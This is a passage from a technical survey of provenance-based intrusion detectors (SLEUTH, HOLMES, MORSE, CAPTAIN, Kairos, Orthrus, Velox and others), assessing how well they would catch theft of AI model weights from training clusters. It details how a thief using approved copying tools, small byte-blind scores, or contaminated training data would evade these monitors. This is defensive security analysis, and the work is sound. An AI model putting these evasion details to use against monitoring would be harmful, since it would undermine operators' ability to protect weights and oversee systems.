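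Containers are hard to audit because they share a host's kernel and may exist for only a few minutes. A collector can preserve a container's events by sending them elsewhere, but they are hard to interpret unless each one identifies the container. Datadog, a monitoring company, chose eBPF partly because it could show which process changed a file and in which container. It then had to handle more than 10 billion file events. *Secure Namespaced Kernel Audit for Containers* describes a way to audit containers through the kernel's access checks. Sekar and colleagues note that a provenance collector built on it still requires a modified kernel, which operators of production systems tend to avoid.

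The host's log also omits the reason a container started. In many clusters, Kubernetes, which starts and stops containers across many hosts, records that information. *Sharpening Kubernetes Audit Logs with Context Awareness* (2025) finds that earlier work on real-time log analysis largely ignores these records. The records could help detect weight theft by showing whether a program that read a checkpoint belonged to a job somebody had requested.

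A graph of one host stops at its network connections. To extend it to a second host, software has to match the sending end of each connection with the receiving end. Pasquier and colleagues use network packets to order events on different machines, but they list distributed systems among their remaining challenges, partly because the collector will not be running on some hosts. Timestamps order events less reliably than packets, because if two clocks differ by a fraction of a second, an effect can appear to come before its cause.

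In an AI cluster, the link between two hosts often passes through object storage. One host uploads a checkpoint and another downloads it an hour later, with no direct connection between them. Joining the two events would require matching them by file name and version in the storage service's log. A platform as busy as ByteDance's would need such matches constantly.

### Protecting the log

An intruder who takes control of a host may also be able to change its log. If the intruder controls the kernel, the collector may record events that never happened or omit ones that did. Provenance systems usually assume that an intruder cannot compromise the kernel. Pasquier and colleagues, for instance, assume that the kernel starts in a trusted state and that the attacker has no physical access to the machine.

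The usual protection is to send records immediately to a separate, locked-down server. Batching leaves records exposed while they wait in the host's memory. With eAudit's settings on a 12-core machine, up to (12 + 8) × 100 = 2,000 records can be waiting at a time. eAudit reduces the risk by sending the most security-relevant events first. In tests by Sekar and colleagues, it had an average of 426 to 1,007 records waiting, depending on the load, compared with 35,000 to 188,000 for sysdig. Only six to nine of eAudit's waiting records were of the more important kinds.

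Some systems use special hardware to make records impossible to change once written. Zhao and colleagues consider this too slow and too dependent on particular equipment for general use or the cloud. RAND's fourth security level nevertheless calls for hardware-protected logs, and a frontier developer could probably accept these drawbacks on the few hosts that store weights.

Zhao and colleagues' own system, Nitro, lets an auditor detect tampering but does not prevent it. The host and the auditor start with the same secret key. For each new record, the host computes a short tag from the current key, the record and the previous tag, then replaces the key and erases the old one. An intruder who arrives later finds only the newest key and cannot produce valid tags for altered versions of earlier records. The auditor, who still has the original key, can recompute the tags and find the mismatch.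 Nitro lost at most about 2% of its log data in the same tests in which QuickLog2 lost up to 98%. *vCause* applies a related idea to logs that a company keeps with a cloud provider, using digests to check the links found between events. Updating these digests takes longer as the graph grows.

A valid chain of tags does not restore deleted records, and it guarantees only records made before the intruder took over the host. After that, the intruder may control what the host logs. If the intruder then copies the weights, the host may hold reliable evidence of the break-in but not of the copying. Investigators would have to rely on records kept outside the host, such as logs from the storage service and the network.

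## Rules that follow data from a sensitive file to the network

A company with a reliable record of reads and connections can use fixed rules to look for theft. Rule-based provenance detectors attach tags to files, processes and connections, and pass the tags along the graph's edges as data moves. They raise an alarm when a forbidden combination occurs, such as an untrusted program sending secret data to the internet. People write the rules, so a basic version can run without first being trained on normal activity.

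### Tags for secrecy and trust

*SLEUTH* (Hossain, Milajerdi and colleagues, 2018) describes a detector that several later ones build on. It has four confidentiality tags (public, private, sensitive and secret) and three trust tags (unknown, benign, and benign with a verified source). Each process has one trust tag for its code and another for its data, since a trustworthy browser may be handling data from an unknown website.

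By default, whatever a process writes takes the highest confidentiality and the lowest trust among its inputs. If a program reads a public manual and then a secret key, everything it writes afterwards counts as secret. This rule can tag far too much data, but if the log is complete, data derived from a secret should not go untagged.

SLEUTH raises an alarm when an event would serve an attacker's goals and an outsider could have influenced it. It has four alarms: a trusted process runs untrusted code, untrusted code changes a trusted file, untrusted code makes data executable, and untrusted code sends confidential data over the network. The last alarm matters most for model weights.

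In an invented example, a company tags a checkpoint as secret, and someone downloads a program from an unknown address and runs it on the same host.

| Event | Program's confidentiality | Program's code trust | Leak alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program starts | Public | Unknown | No, but running untrusted code sets off a separate alarm |
| It reads the checkpoint | Secret | Unknown | No |
| It sends data to an outside address | Secret | Unknown | Yes |

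The program already has both tags when it opens its connection, so the detector does not have to search back through the graph. The rule would work just as well if the program had renamed the checkpoint or compressed it into a new file, because the resulting file would also be tagged secret.

If the company's approved copying program sent the same checkpoint to the same address, its code would count as benign and the leak alarm would not go off. A simpler rule that raised an alarm whenever secret data left the host, regardless of whether the code was trusted, would catch both transfers, but it would also flag every nightly backup.

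### What the developers reported

The early results are dated and come mostly from exercises that DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran between 2016 and 2019. In these exercises, a hired team attacked computers while ordinary work continued on them. Some of the computers ran Windows 7 or a 2012 version of Linux, and none of the published descriptions mention an AI cluster.

SLEUTH processed eight attack campaigns containing about 73 million events and found evidence of data theft in all of them. Hossain and colleagues report that it correctly tied 174 files, programs and connections to the attacks and missed two, because nobody had listed the relevant files as sensitive. On four of the developers' own servers, more than 30 million harmless events set off no alarms, although this required a special rule for software updates.

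In another test, SLEUTH raised 159 leak alarms in about 79 hours on one Linux host. When the developers merged the two trust tags, so that a process became untrusted merely by reading untrusted data, the number rose to about 122,000. Dropping the trust condition would produce at least that many, since any transfer that raises an alarm with the condition would also raise one without it. But a company would have to drop the condition to catch an employee who steals weights with approved software.

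*HOLMES* (Milajerdi, Gjomemo and colleagues, 2018) reduces false alarms by requiring several signs of an attack. It matches events to known attacker techniques, which it sorts into seven stages, from initial compromise to clearing tracks. A process matches the data-leak technique if it sends data to an address outside a trusted list and information flows link the process to both an earlier compromise and earlier reconnaissance, such as reading a sensitive file. HOLMES ignores links that would have required the attacker to take over too many unrelated processes.

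HOLMES then scores each group of linked events. It gives each of the seven stages a severity of 2, 6, 8 or 10, or 1 if nothing matched, and raises that number to a power that increases from 1.1 for the first stage to 1.7 for the last. The score is the product of the seven results. Nine staged attacks scored between 608 and about 4.6 million, while harmless activity never scored above 338. The developers then set a threshold of 1,378 for a two-week live test with attacks they did not know beforehand. They observed no missed attacks, but system administrators who logged in from untrusted addresses set off some false alarms.

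The same formula suggests that HOLMES would do badly against an insider. If an employee read a checkpoint and sent it to an outside address, the read would count as reconnaissance with severity 6 and the transfer as a leak with severity 8. The score would be 6^1.4 × 8^1.6, or about 342, which is barely above the highest harmless score and only a quarter of the live threshold. In practice it would be lower, because neither step matches unless a compromise came first.

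CamQuery, which Pasquier and colleagues built on their CamFlow collector, can check each data flow before it happens. Its data-loss-prevention query puts a "confidential" label on chosen files and passes it along when processes read, write, send, receive or start other processes. If the label reaches a socket, the query raises a warning, whether or not the program is trusted. An earlier system searched the stored graph before every transmission. That search took 21 milliseconds on a test graph and would take longer as the graph grew. CamQuery avoids the search because the label is already at the socket.

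Queries that run inside the kernel can block a transfer, while those that run outside it can only report one. In Pasquier and colleagues' benchmarks, the query added about one percentage point to the running-time overhead of recording events. They did not measure how many harmless transfers the query would flag.

### A training job under the same rule

A training job would trigger the simple version of the rule too often for it to be useful. Suppose a job resumes from a secret checkpoint on 500 hosts. On each host, a training process reads its share of the weights and is marked secret. It then exchanges data with other hosts, writes a progress log, reports to a monitoring service and saves new checkpoints. If each process opened connections to 20 other hosts, CamQuery's query would raise at least 10,000 warnings early in training.

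The tag would also spread beyond the job, causing the same dependence explosion that links cause. The progress log and the program that displays it would both be tagged as secret, so an engineer who opened a chart of the training progress would set off an alarm. If the company passed tags between hosts, every machine that received a message from the job would spread the tag further.

The tags could be incomplete as well as excessive, because they would not follow data that moved between GPUs without a recorded system call.

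SLEUTH's leak rule would raise fewer alarms, because the company would presumably trust its own training software. However, trust is harder to maintain in an AI laboratory than on an office computer. Hossain and colleagues did not expect ordinary users to download unknown code from random websites, but researchers often try new packages. AI agents that browse the web would make trust even harder to maintain. Under SLEUTH's default rules, a script that an agent wrote after reading an unknown website would be untrusted code, and running it would set off an alarm.

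The obvious remedy is to write exceptions. SLEUTH has several, including one for the remote-login server, which must handle untrusted addresses, and one for a history file that every command shell reads and writes. Under its rule for software updates, the installer counts as trusted because another program has already checked the packages. A training cluster would need exceptions for storage, logging, monitoring, evaluation and traffic between training hosts, and somebody would have to revise them whenever the software changed. Each exception would also give a thief who controlled the exempted program a permitted way to move secret data.

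### Letting tags fade

Later systems reduce the need for exceptions by letting tags weaken. Hossain, Sheikhi and Sekar, in *Combating Dependence Explosion in Forensic Analysis Using Alternative Tag Propagation Semantics*, introduce a successor to SLEUTH called MORSE, which uses numbers as tags. For confidentiality, 0 is the most secret and 1 is public, and anything below 0.5 counts as confidential. In a trusted process, the tag drifts towards 0.75. If it starts at *v*₀, then after *n* periods it is

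*v*ₙ = *v*₀*d*ⁿ + 0.75(1 − *d*ⁿ),

where *d* is a number below 1 that sets the speed. A process that has just read a fully secret file starts at 0 and stops counting as confidential once *d*ⁿ falls to one third. MORSE does not let the tags of suspicious processes fade. It also weakens a tag slightly each time a trusted process writes to a file. Together, these changes cut false alarms by more than a factor of ten without missing any significant attacker activity in the developers' tests.

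The reasoning behind weakening tags suits passwords better than weights. Hossain, Sheikhi and Sekar argue that well-designed programs use a password or key quickly and then erase it, or at least keep it out of their output. An inference server holds a model's weights in memory for as long as it runs, perhaps for weeks, so a faded tag would be wrong for most of that time. Weakening the tag on each write also suits weights poorly, because a copy is as valuable as the original.

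*Marlin* (2024), a paper on a later detector, describes removing tags after a set time or number of steps, because tags that spread too far could make the method unusable. Li and colleagues warn that such methods only mitigate dependence explosion and may introduce new vulnerabilities. A company could exempt the weights' tags from fading, but the training job would then set off as many alarms as it did originally.

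### Allowing some destinations

A list of allowed destinations is a better fit. MORSE's leak rule exempts sockets that the company has authorised for confidential data, so the company could authorise connections to the training cluster's own hosts and storage servers and get warnings only about other destinations. The 10,000 warnings in the example would disappear if all the connections stayed inside the cluster.

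The list would work less well for cloud storage, where the same service may hold both the company's files and a stranger's. A host's log might show the same address for an authorised upload and a theft. An inference server also has to reply to customers whose addresses nobody can list in advance, so the list can't stop weights from leaking through the server's replies.

HOLMES also narrows an exception by limiting how much data it covers. It measures how many bytes usually pass between a process and a file or socket during normal operation, and ignores a familiar event only while the total stays below that level. Legitimate programs often read the whole checkpoint, so a limit on reads would do little to protect weights. A limit on bytes sent could be much more useful for an evaluation job that reads hundreds of gigabytes and returns a few kilobytes of scores.

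### Learning the settings

CAPTAIN, the detector that Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating Gradients to Rules*, presented, keeps MORSE's rules but learns many of their settings from harmless activity. It adjusts how much trust each file or address starts with, how strongly each kind of event passes a tag on, and the threshold at which each event raises an alarm. The second adjustment uses a number *g* between 0 and 1:

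new tag = *g* × incoming tag + (1 − *g*) × old tag.

All the settings start at strict or neutral values. CAPTAIN treats every alarm in the training data as false and changes the settings that contributed to it, with a penalty for moving them far from their starting values. This should leave the rules strict wherever they raised no alarms in training.

In one example, a mail program regularly fetched messages from a server whose trust started at 0. CAPTAIN raised the server's trust to 0.488 and lowered the alarm threshold from 0.5 to 0.478 for a file the program often created. Creating that file no longer set off an alarm, because the server's trust was now above the threshold. An unfamiliar file from the same server still did, because its threshold remained at 0.5.

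Wang and colleagues compared CAPTAIN with their own reimplementation of MORSE. The table lists false alarms on four DARPA datasets and on three environments that they simulated with help from a security operations centre.

| Dataset | All false alarms, MORSE | All false alarms, CAPTAIN | Leak false alarms, MORSE | Leak false alarms, CAPTAIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE, exercise 3 | 52,100 | 3,780 | 955 | 14 |
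| CADETS, exercise 3 | 13,400 | 343 | 96 | 50 |
| TRACE, exercise 5 | 483,000 | 101,000 | 26,900 | 1,200 |
| CADETS, exercise 5 | 1,830,000 | 6,640 | 7,870 | 2 |
| Simulated cloud server | 3,310 | 94 | 22 | 21 |
| Simulated streaming server | 203 | 69 | 14 | 7 |
| Simulated development server | 60 | 38 | 23 | 22 |

Wang and colleagues summarise this as an average reduction of more than 90%. The exact figure is uncertain, since another comparison in the same paper gives 22,500 and 1,099 false alarms for the first dataset. CAPTAIN does not seem to have lost any detections as a result, since it found as many malicious nodes as MORSE did on three of the DARPA datasets.

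The leak columns matter most for weight theft, and their results are much less consistent. CAPTAIN removed nearly all the false leak alarms in one dataset but only one of 22 on the simulated cloud server, which is probably the closest of the seven to an AI company's hosts. This result comes from a few alarms in one simulation and may not hold for other cloud servers. Still, a company could not assume that the average reduction would apply to leak alarms.

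CAPTAIN's developers set confidentiality tags by hand because they found the tags hard to learn from false alarms. A company that knows where its weights are could do the same without much trouble. A bigger problem is that CAPTAIN's leak rule, like SLEUTH's, applies only to processes with low trust. Learning could reduce the rule's false alarms, but the rule still wouldn't cover a trusted program that someone misuses.

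CAPTAIN's settings are specific to particular programs, events and objects, so a new storage address would keep the strict default setting. That is useful if the address belongs to a thief. But training jobs may move between hosts from day to day, and the new hosts' addresses could set off the same false alarms again unless the company groups them under one name.

### Few secret files and many permitted readers

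Rules have an advantage in protecting weights because a defender knows in advance which files to tag. SLEUTH's two misses came from an incomplete list of sensitive files, and a list of checkpoints is much easier to maintain than a list of everything sensitive in an office. Tags can also follow the forgotten copies that RAND warns about. If a researcher copies a checkpoint under another name, the copy is tagged secret as soon as the program writes it, even if the security team never learns of it.

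These rules are hard to apply to programs that are allowed to read those files, which on a platform like ByteDance's include a steady stream of evaluation jobs. Each program that reads the files is then labeled secret itself and needs permission to send its results somewhere. Exempting these programs means missing a theft carried out through one of them, but applying the rule to them will set off alarms constantly.

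In one of the red-team exercises, the attackers logged in with stolen credentials and ran ransomware disguised as a common clean-up tool. MORSE raised no alarm at the login, but it did when they ran the program, because the program had come from an unknown internet address. Such rules may therefore catch a thief with a valid password who brings in new software, though they offer much less protection against one who needs only the software already on the host.

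CamQuery could stop a checkpoint from leaving a host, but one mistaken block could halt a training job spread across hundreds of hosts. A company would probably accept that risk first on a few storage hosts, where it can list every program allowed to read the weights and every address allowed to receive them.

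## Learning normal behaviour without labelled attacks

An anomaly detector learns normal behaviour from the log, so nobody has to write the exceptions that fixed rules need for storage, evaluation and monitoring jobs. Several recent provenance detectors share a scoring rule simple enough to work out by hand, and doing so suggests that a theft of weights with the usual tools would probably score as normal.

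### A period assumed to be clean

Developers usually divide the log by time. The detector learns from one part, which they believe contains no attack. They hold back a second harmless part, called validation data, to see how high ordinary activity can score, and then run the detector on new events. In one test, *Kairos* was trained on one day of logs from six Windows hosts, validated on another day and tested on three days that included attacks.

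They assume that no attacker influences the hosts during training and that the training period covers normal behaviour thoroughly. *UNICORN* (Han, Pasquier and colleagues, 2020) makes the same two assumptions, but meeting one makes the other harder to meet. A week of logs from an AI cluster might not include a model release or the recovery of a failed training run. A longer period would cover more of the cluster's work, but an intruder is more likely to have been present for some of it. Intruders can go unnoticed for so long that even several months of logs could fall entirely within one intrusion.

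### From whole graphs to single nodes

The main designs differ in what they learn and in how much of the graph an alarm covers.

| Detector | What it learns | What an alarm covers |
|---|---|---|
| Unicorn | What summaries of the whole graph look like during normal operation | The whole graph |
| ThreaTrace and Flash | To predict a node's type from its surroundings | A node |
| Magic | To fill in hidden details of nodes and predict which nodes are linked | A node |
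| NodLink | To reproduce a summary of each process | A group of linked processes |
| Kairos | To predict an event's type from the history of both nodes | A series of time windows |
| Orthrus | To predict an event's type from recent events around both nodes | A node |
| Velox | To predict an event's type from the names of both nodes | A node |

Unicorn gives each node a simple label, then repeatedly expands it with the labels of the incoming edges and the nodes they come from. In the five-node example, the copying program's label would mean "a process that read a file" after one round and "a process that read a file that another process wrote" after two. Unicorn counts the nodes with each label and compresses the counts into a sketch of fixed size, so it need not keep the graph in memory. It groups the sketches from normal operation into clusters, which might correspond to starting up or serving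 requests. It raises an alarm when a later sketch is far from every cluster.

Unicorn gradually reduces the weight of old activity unless recent events still depend on it, so an intruder can't escape detection simply by waiting. Its weakness is that a small theft barely changes the whole graph. If a theft added five nodes with unfamiliar labels to a normal graph of 10,000, the label counts with and without the theft would still be about 99.9% alike. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021) make this objection in *threaTrace*, using an attack in which less than 1% of the nodes were malicious. Even if the theft set off an alarm, an analyst would have to search the whole graph for the five nodes.

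ThreaTrace, built by Wang and colleagues, scores individual nodes using a graph neural network, which describes each node by combining information from its neighbours. The network learns to predict each node's type, and ThreaTrace treats a node as suspicious when the prediction is wrong. In one example, a malicious process opened thousands of connections to scan other machines, unlike any ordinary process on the host. ThreaTrace trains several models because harmless nodes vary so much, and it waits for a set time before deciding whether the suspicious nodes justify an alarm.

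Flash uses the same prediction task but adds information from names and paths. Predicting types is probably a weak test for weight theft, because a program that copies a checkpoint for a thief still reads files and sends data like any other copying process.

Magic hides some details of the nodes during training and learns to restore them. It also learns to predict the graph's structure, according to the documentation of PIDSMaker, the codebase in which Bilot and colleagues reimplemented eight detectors. Predicting structure is closer to what someone guarding model weights would want, since they would want to know whether a particular program normally connects to a particular address. But Magic ignores names, so it cannot distinguish a checkpoint from any other file with similar surroundings in the graph.

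NodLink summarises each process's command line and the files and network addresses it uses, then scores the process by how badly a small neural network reproduces that summary. It joins suspicious processes into a compact graph for an analyst to read.

### How an event becomes an alarm

Kairos, Orthrus and Velox all learn to predict the type of each event, such as a read, a write or a send. For every event, the model divides a probability of 1 among the possible types. If it gives probability *p* to the type that really occurred, the event's loss is

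*L* = −ln *p*.

The loss is close to zero when the model confidently predicts the right type and large when it confidently predicts a wrong one. Kairos processes these losses further, but Orthrus turns them into alarms in three steps, as Jiang, Bilot and colleagues (2025), in *Orthrus*, and the PIDSMaker documentation describe:

1. A node's score is the highest loss among its events.
2. The threshold is the highest score in the harmless validation data.
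3. The detector flags any node that scores above the threshold.

Velox also calibrates its threshold on validation data and flags the nodes at either end of a high-scoring event.

In an invented example, the threshold is 5.2, meaning the model gave its worst-predicted validation event a probability of about 0.0055. The detector then scores four new events.

| Event | Probability given to the true type | Loss | Above 5.2? |
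|---|---|---|---|
| A program executes a file stored among the logs | 0.001 | 6.9 | Yes |
| The usual copying program reads a checkpoint | 0.95 | 0.05 | No |
| The copying program sends data to the usual storage server | 0.95 | 0.05 | No |
| The copying program sends data to an address absent from training | 0.60 | 0.51 | No |

The copying program's score is 0.51, about a tenth of the threshold. Its read of the checkpoint has a loss of 0.05 wherever the data ends up, because the model scores the read before the data goes anywhere. The later send can have a different loss, since the address is one of the model's inputs, but the model predicts only the type of event between the program and the address, not whether the two should be connected at all. A copying program mostly uses its connections to send data, so "send" is likely to be the right prediction even when the server belongs to a thief.

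An unfamiliar address alone would not trigger an alarm either. If the address gave the model no basis for predicting the event type, the model might assign equal probability to each of the nine types that Kairos uses. The loss would then be ln 9, or about 2.2, which is less than half the threshold of 5.2. An event exceeds that threshold only if the model gave its type a probability below about 0.55%.

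The same weakness appeared in a DARPA test in which attackers took over a Firefox browser and connected it to two malicious addresses. Kairos detected the attack because the attackers did other unusual things, but it left both connections out of its reconstruction because their losses were low. The paper explains that browsers routinely exchange data with outside addresses, so such events are difficult to classify without something like a list of allowed or blocked addresses. A thief who used an approved copying program might not do anything else unusual enough for Kairos to detect.

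A single strange event in the validation data can raise the threshold for every node. If the model assigned a rare maintenance task a probability of 0.0005, the threshold would rise to 7.6 and the first event in the table would no longer set off an alarm. Adding validation data can raise this kind of threshold but cannot lower it.

### Kairos, Orthrus and Velox

Kairos gives every node a state, a list of 100 numbers that summarises its history. The state starts at zero and changes with each event. To predict a new event, a temporal graph network combines the states of the two nodes with those of up to 20 neighbours and the times of earlier events. Kairos also converts each path into numbers one level at a time, so files in the same folder get similar numbers. A new checkpoint saved in the usual place would resemble the previous ones, which should prevent some false alarms.

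Kairos groups events into 15-minute windows. A node is suspicious if it meets two conditions. First, at least one of its events must have a loss more than 1.5 standard deviations above the window's average. Second, the node must be rare, which Kairos measures as

ln(*N* / (*N*ᵥ + 1)),

where *N* is the number of windows and *N*ᵥ is the number in which the node appeared. If the usual copying program appeared in 900 of 1,000 windows, its rarity would be 0.1, compared with 6.9 for a program that had never appeared. The copying program would probably fail the rarity test whatever it did. A thief's server would pass as a new address, but it would also need an event with a high loss.

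Kairos counts appearances separately for each node, so every newly named checkpoint would also be rare by that measure. An ordinary save would then look suspicious unless its loss was low.

Kairos groups windows that share a suspicious node into a queue. Each window's score is the average of its high losses, and the queue's score is the product of its windows' scores. For example, windows scoring 3, 4 and 5 give a queue score of 60. Kairos raises an alarm when this product exceeds a threshold based on harmless validation data. Evidence can therefore build up over a slow intrusion that leaves only a few odd events in each window. This would help detect a thief who spent days exploring the cluster, but not one whose only suspicious activity was a single quick transfer.

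Orthrus computes its probabilities from a shorter history. It converts names and paths into numbers with word2vec, a method that gives similar numbers to words that appear in similar contexts. It then collects each node's most recent events and learns how much weight to give each one. A small second network uses the results for an event's two nodes to predict the event's type.

After applying the threshold, Orthrus divides the flagged nodes into two groups by score and reports only the higher group. If four nodes scored 5.4, 5.9, 9.8 and 10.3, it would report the last two and dismiss the others as harmless. This cuts false alarms, but an unrelated software update with a very high score could cause Orthrus to dismiss a theft that scored just above the threshold. Orthrus then follows causal links from the reported nodes to reconstruct the path of the attack.

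Velox is much simpler. It feeds the word2vec vectors for the two nodes' names, paths or addresses to a small neural network, which predicts the event's type without using neighbouring nodes or earlier events. Bilot, Jiang and colleagues (2025) report in *Sometimes Simpler is Better* that Velox still achieved state-of-the-art detection on five of seven DARPA datasets.

Bilot and Pasquier write that they did not expect names alone to work so well, and they question whether the datasets are realistic. Their result is a poor guide to weight theft, where the program, the file and perhaps even the storage service may have familiar names. Velox also scores the read of a checkpoint and the later transfer separately, so it detects anomalies without using the path between them, even though that path was the main reason to build a graph.

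Newer detectors add to the basic rule. *Host Behavioral Consistency Modeling for Causal and Interpretable Intrusion Detection* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) still predicts event types and uses the highest validation score as the threshold, but it keeps an alarm only if a time-ordered path connects the flagged node to a network socket or to an interactive program such as a command shell. A theft over the network would meet this condition, but so would much of the ordinary work on a cluster.

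*Beyond Nodes vs. Edges* (2026) presents ProvFusion, which scores each node in seven ways and decides by a vote. Combining scores could help detect a theft that looks normal by event type, but only if enough of the seven respond to it.

### No measure of how much data moves

The size of the transfer is probably the clearest sign of weight theft, but none of these detectors appears to use byte counts as an input. Kairos uses paths, network addresses, ports, event types and times. PIDSMaker's *Tasks* documentation page lists the input options for its versions of ThreaTrace, Flash, Magic, NodLink, Kairos, Orthrus and Velox. These include node types, names, event types, times and the number of edges into and out of a node, but not the amount of data. Unicorn's summaries rely on labels and the order of events, and Xu and colleagues list no measure of volume among their inputs.

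The number of events is a rough substitute for the amount of data read. A model that counts edges might detect the 840,000 one-megabyte reads needed for the large checkpoint described earlier. But a one-megabyte read counts the same as a one-kilobyte read, and Orthrus removes redundant edges before training.

Even if every read stayed in the graph, the scoring rule would not add them up. A program with 840,000 reads that each had a loss of 0.05 would score 0.05, the same as a program with one such read. Kairos uses more information, including past events and their timing. Kairos gives the example of a sudden flood of network connections, which might stand out even if the same number would be normal over a longer period. A burst of checkpoint reads might stand out in the same way on an office computer. On a training host, where such bursts happen many times a day, Kairos would probably learn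 to treat them as normal.

Anomaly detection can measure volume, as HOLMES does by learning byte limits. The newer systems concentrate on which events occur, so they are better suited to detecting attacks that bring in unfamiliar programs than thefts that repeat an ordinary transfer on a larger scale or to a different destination.

### Training without labels, choosing with them

These detectors need no examples of attacks for training, but developers often use labelled attacks to choose among versions of a detector, so "low-label" describes them better than "label-free". Training a neural network usually involves many passes through the data, and the network may detect attacks much better after one pass than after another. PIDSMaker offers two ways to pick the best version, one based on how precisely it detects the attacks and the other on how well it separates them from false alarms. Both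 require labelled attacks.

The choice of settings also depends on attack data. The Kairos paper compares different state sizes, neighbourhood sizes and window lengths on datasets that contain attacks, and reports which worked best. Varying the window from 5 to 30 minutes made little difference in one dataset, but 60-minute windows led to more missed attacks. An AI company could adopt the recommended settings without any labels of its own, but it would then be trying to detect the theft of weights with settings chosen using attacks on browsers and mail servers.

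A company would also have trouble telling whether training had worked. Bilot and colleagues found that training the same detector again from scratch could produce significantly different results. PIDSMaker therefore repeats an experiment five times by default and reports the standard deviation as a percentage of the average. In their 2026 paper on the framework, Bilot and colleagues suggest that results vary because the model is trained to predict ordinary events but used to detect attacks. This training doesn't guarantee that the model will learn the features that reveal an attack, so only some runs happen to learn them.

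A low loss on ordinary activity does not show that a detector would catch a theft. To test that, a company would need labelled examples, which it could get by staging thefts on its own cluster. Bilot and colleagues propose research into training with a small number of labelled attacks, which would make the detector more reliable but partly dependent on labels.

### If an attacker is present during training

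If the supposedly clean period contains an attack, the detector may miss similar attacks later, without any visible error. Suppose an intruder's program copied checkpoints every night while the detector's training data was being collected. The model could learn this activity as normal and predict those reads with a probability of 0.95, so that they scored 0.05 from then on. If the intruder appeared only in the validation data, the model would not have learned the activity, but the threshold would rise to match it. In the earlier example, an event with a loss of 6.9 would set the threshold at 6.9, and an identical event later would not exceed it.

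There is little evidence on how often a detector would miss an attack because its training data contained one. Kairos, trained on a day of logs that included an attack, still detected an attack on another day. Its developers call this kind of test misleading, because the attackers did different things on the two days. Weight theft might be more repetitive, with the same program copying each new checkpoint, which would make it harder to detect. In 2023, the developers knew of only one provenance detector that had been tested in depth against contaminated training data, and it monitored only software installations.

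Unicorn reduces the risk by freezing its model after the training period, so an intruder who arrives later cannot gradually train it to accept an attack. Freezing does not help against an intruder who was there from the start. It also does not help with employees who already use the approved copying tools, because their ordinary work should be in the training data. If one of them later steals weights in the same way, the detector will already have learned most of the steps as normal.

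### When ordinary work changes

A frozen model also goes out of date through concept drift, as new software, staff and kinds of work can produce harmless events that were absent from the training data. Bilot and colleagues note that software updates, maintenance and bursts of authorised activity often receive high anomaly scores. The usual test datasets rarely mark such events separately, so it is hard to measure how well a detector handles them.

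Drift would probably be a frequent problem in an AI laboratory. A new model may come with new file paths, different training software and a different arrangement of GPUs. Similar names and folders would reduce the effect of some of these changes, but not of a move to a new storage system or a new way of saving checkpoints.

The standard remedy is to train the model further on the activity that caused false alarms. In one DARPA dataset, a screen-capture program that had not appeared in training caused false alarms on two days. Kairos retrained its model on the false alarms from the first day and tested it on the second. The model went from flagging two harmless windows to none out of 89, and it still detected all six windows that contained attack activity. The result is encouraging, but it involves only one new program and two false alarms.

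Retraining also makes it less safe to assume that the training data is clean, as the developers acknowledge, because the new logs could include an attacker's activity. An analyst who mistakes a theft for a backup and marks it as a false alarm would train the detector to ignore the next theft. A company would have to check each alarm before using it for training, perhaps by comparing it with job requests and approvals to access the weights. Checking an alarm takes longer than dismissing it, and the work grows with the number of false alarms.

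### What it costs to train and run

Training requires substantial hardware, though not by the standards of an AI company. Bilot and colleagues recommend at least 100 gigabytes of main memory for the smallest datasets in PIDSMaker and 500 gigabytes for the largest, along with a GPU with 20 to 40 gigabytes of memory. These figures are high partly because PIDSMaker keeps most of the data in memory to save time. They report that training can take several days, and their comparison of eight detectors and many variants used 453 days of computing in total.

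Running a detector continuously may be harder, because the amount of computation grows with the number of events and hosts. In its main test, Kairos took about 12 seconds to process a typical 15-minute window of 57,000 events, and 229 seconds to process the busiest window, which had 2.5 million. At the busiest window's rate of about 11,000 events a second, the 840,000 reads of a large checkpoint would take about 76 seconds to process.

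The developers of Kairos consider this fast enough, citing earlier work in which a busy host generated fewer than 10,000 events a second. Sekar and colleagues, however, put the number of system calls on a busy host in the millions. At a million events a second, Kairos would need about 90 seconds to process each second of activity. A cluster of 1,000 hosts, each producing 10,000 events a second, would need about 900 copies of Kairos, although one server might run several. Monitoring only the hosts that store weights would need much less computing power.

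Velox needs far less time and memory than Orthrus. Bilot and Pasquier argue that real-time detection requires running the model after every event, which heavy graph networks cannot do for large numbers of hosts. This gives Velox a practical advantage, even though it uses less information about each event.

Fast detection matters more for weight theft than for the slow intrusions these systems usually target. Kairos's developers justify its 15-minute windows by arguing that such attackers work slowly, and in one of their examples almost an hour passed between two steps. Copying three terabytes of weights over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection would take about 40 minutes. If the transfer began at the start of a window and Kairos then needed nearly four minutes to process that window, about 1.4 terabytes would have left before the first alarm.

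## What the published accuracy figures measure

Papers on provenance detectors often report near-perfect accuracy, but most of their figures come from a few recordings of staged attacks that DARPA released between 2018 and 2020. Since 2025, several research groups have rerun the detectors on those recordings and obtained much lower figures. In one case, the alarms were identical and only the scoring differed.

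### The DARPA recordings

Most tests use Engagements 3 and 5, two exercises that DARPA's Transparent Computing programme held in 2018 and 2019. Five teams each used their own collector to record the attacked computers, and the datasets are named after the collectors: CADETS, ClearScope, FiveDirections, THEIA and TRACE. Jiang and colleagues describe the exercises as two-week simulations. The harmless activity included web browsing, email and remote logins, while the attackers exploited browsers, ran malicious programs and leaked sensitive data. FKIE-CAD, a German research group that catalogues security datasets, says the attackers in Engagement 5 worked only from nine to five on weekdays.

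OpTC (Operationally Transparent Cyber) began as a test of scale in which DARPA's contractors expanded a test network from two Windows 10 hosts to 1,000. The public data cover 500 of them, according to FKIE-CAD. Majorczyk, Pilastre and Dijoud (2025) date the recording to 16–25 September 2019, with three attacks in the last three days. They later released a *Corrected version of the DARPA OpTC dataset* because some of the original event identifiers were wrong.

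Keromytis (2018), in *DARPA Transparent Computing Program Data Release*, offered the Engagement 3 files "as-is", with no warranty that they were correct or useful. Guerra and colleagues have since measured some of the gaps. CADETS includes paths for only 14% of its files. Without a path, a detector cannot tell from a file's name whether it is a checkpoint or a temporary file. FiveDirections includes command lines for only 3% of its processes and has breaks of up to 8.5 days. In TRACE and THEIA, more than half of the raw events refer to something that does not resolve to a process, a file or a network connection, so the usual graph builders drop them.

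PIDSMaker, the shared framework of Bilot and colleagues, includes 13 of these recordings, ten from the two engagements and three from OpTC. None of the published descriptions mention a GPU cluster, a job that saves or loads model checkpoints, or an attempt to steal weights. The leaks of sensitive data are the nearest equivalent, but office computers, unlike training clusters, do not normally send the same sensitive files across a network all day.

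### Regular background, conspicuous attacks

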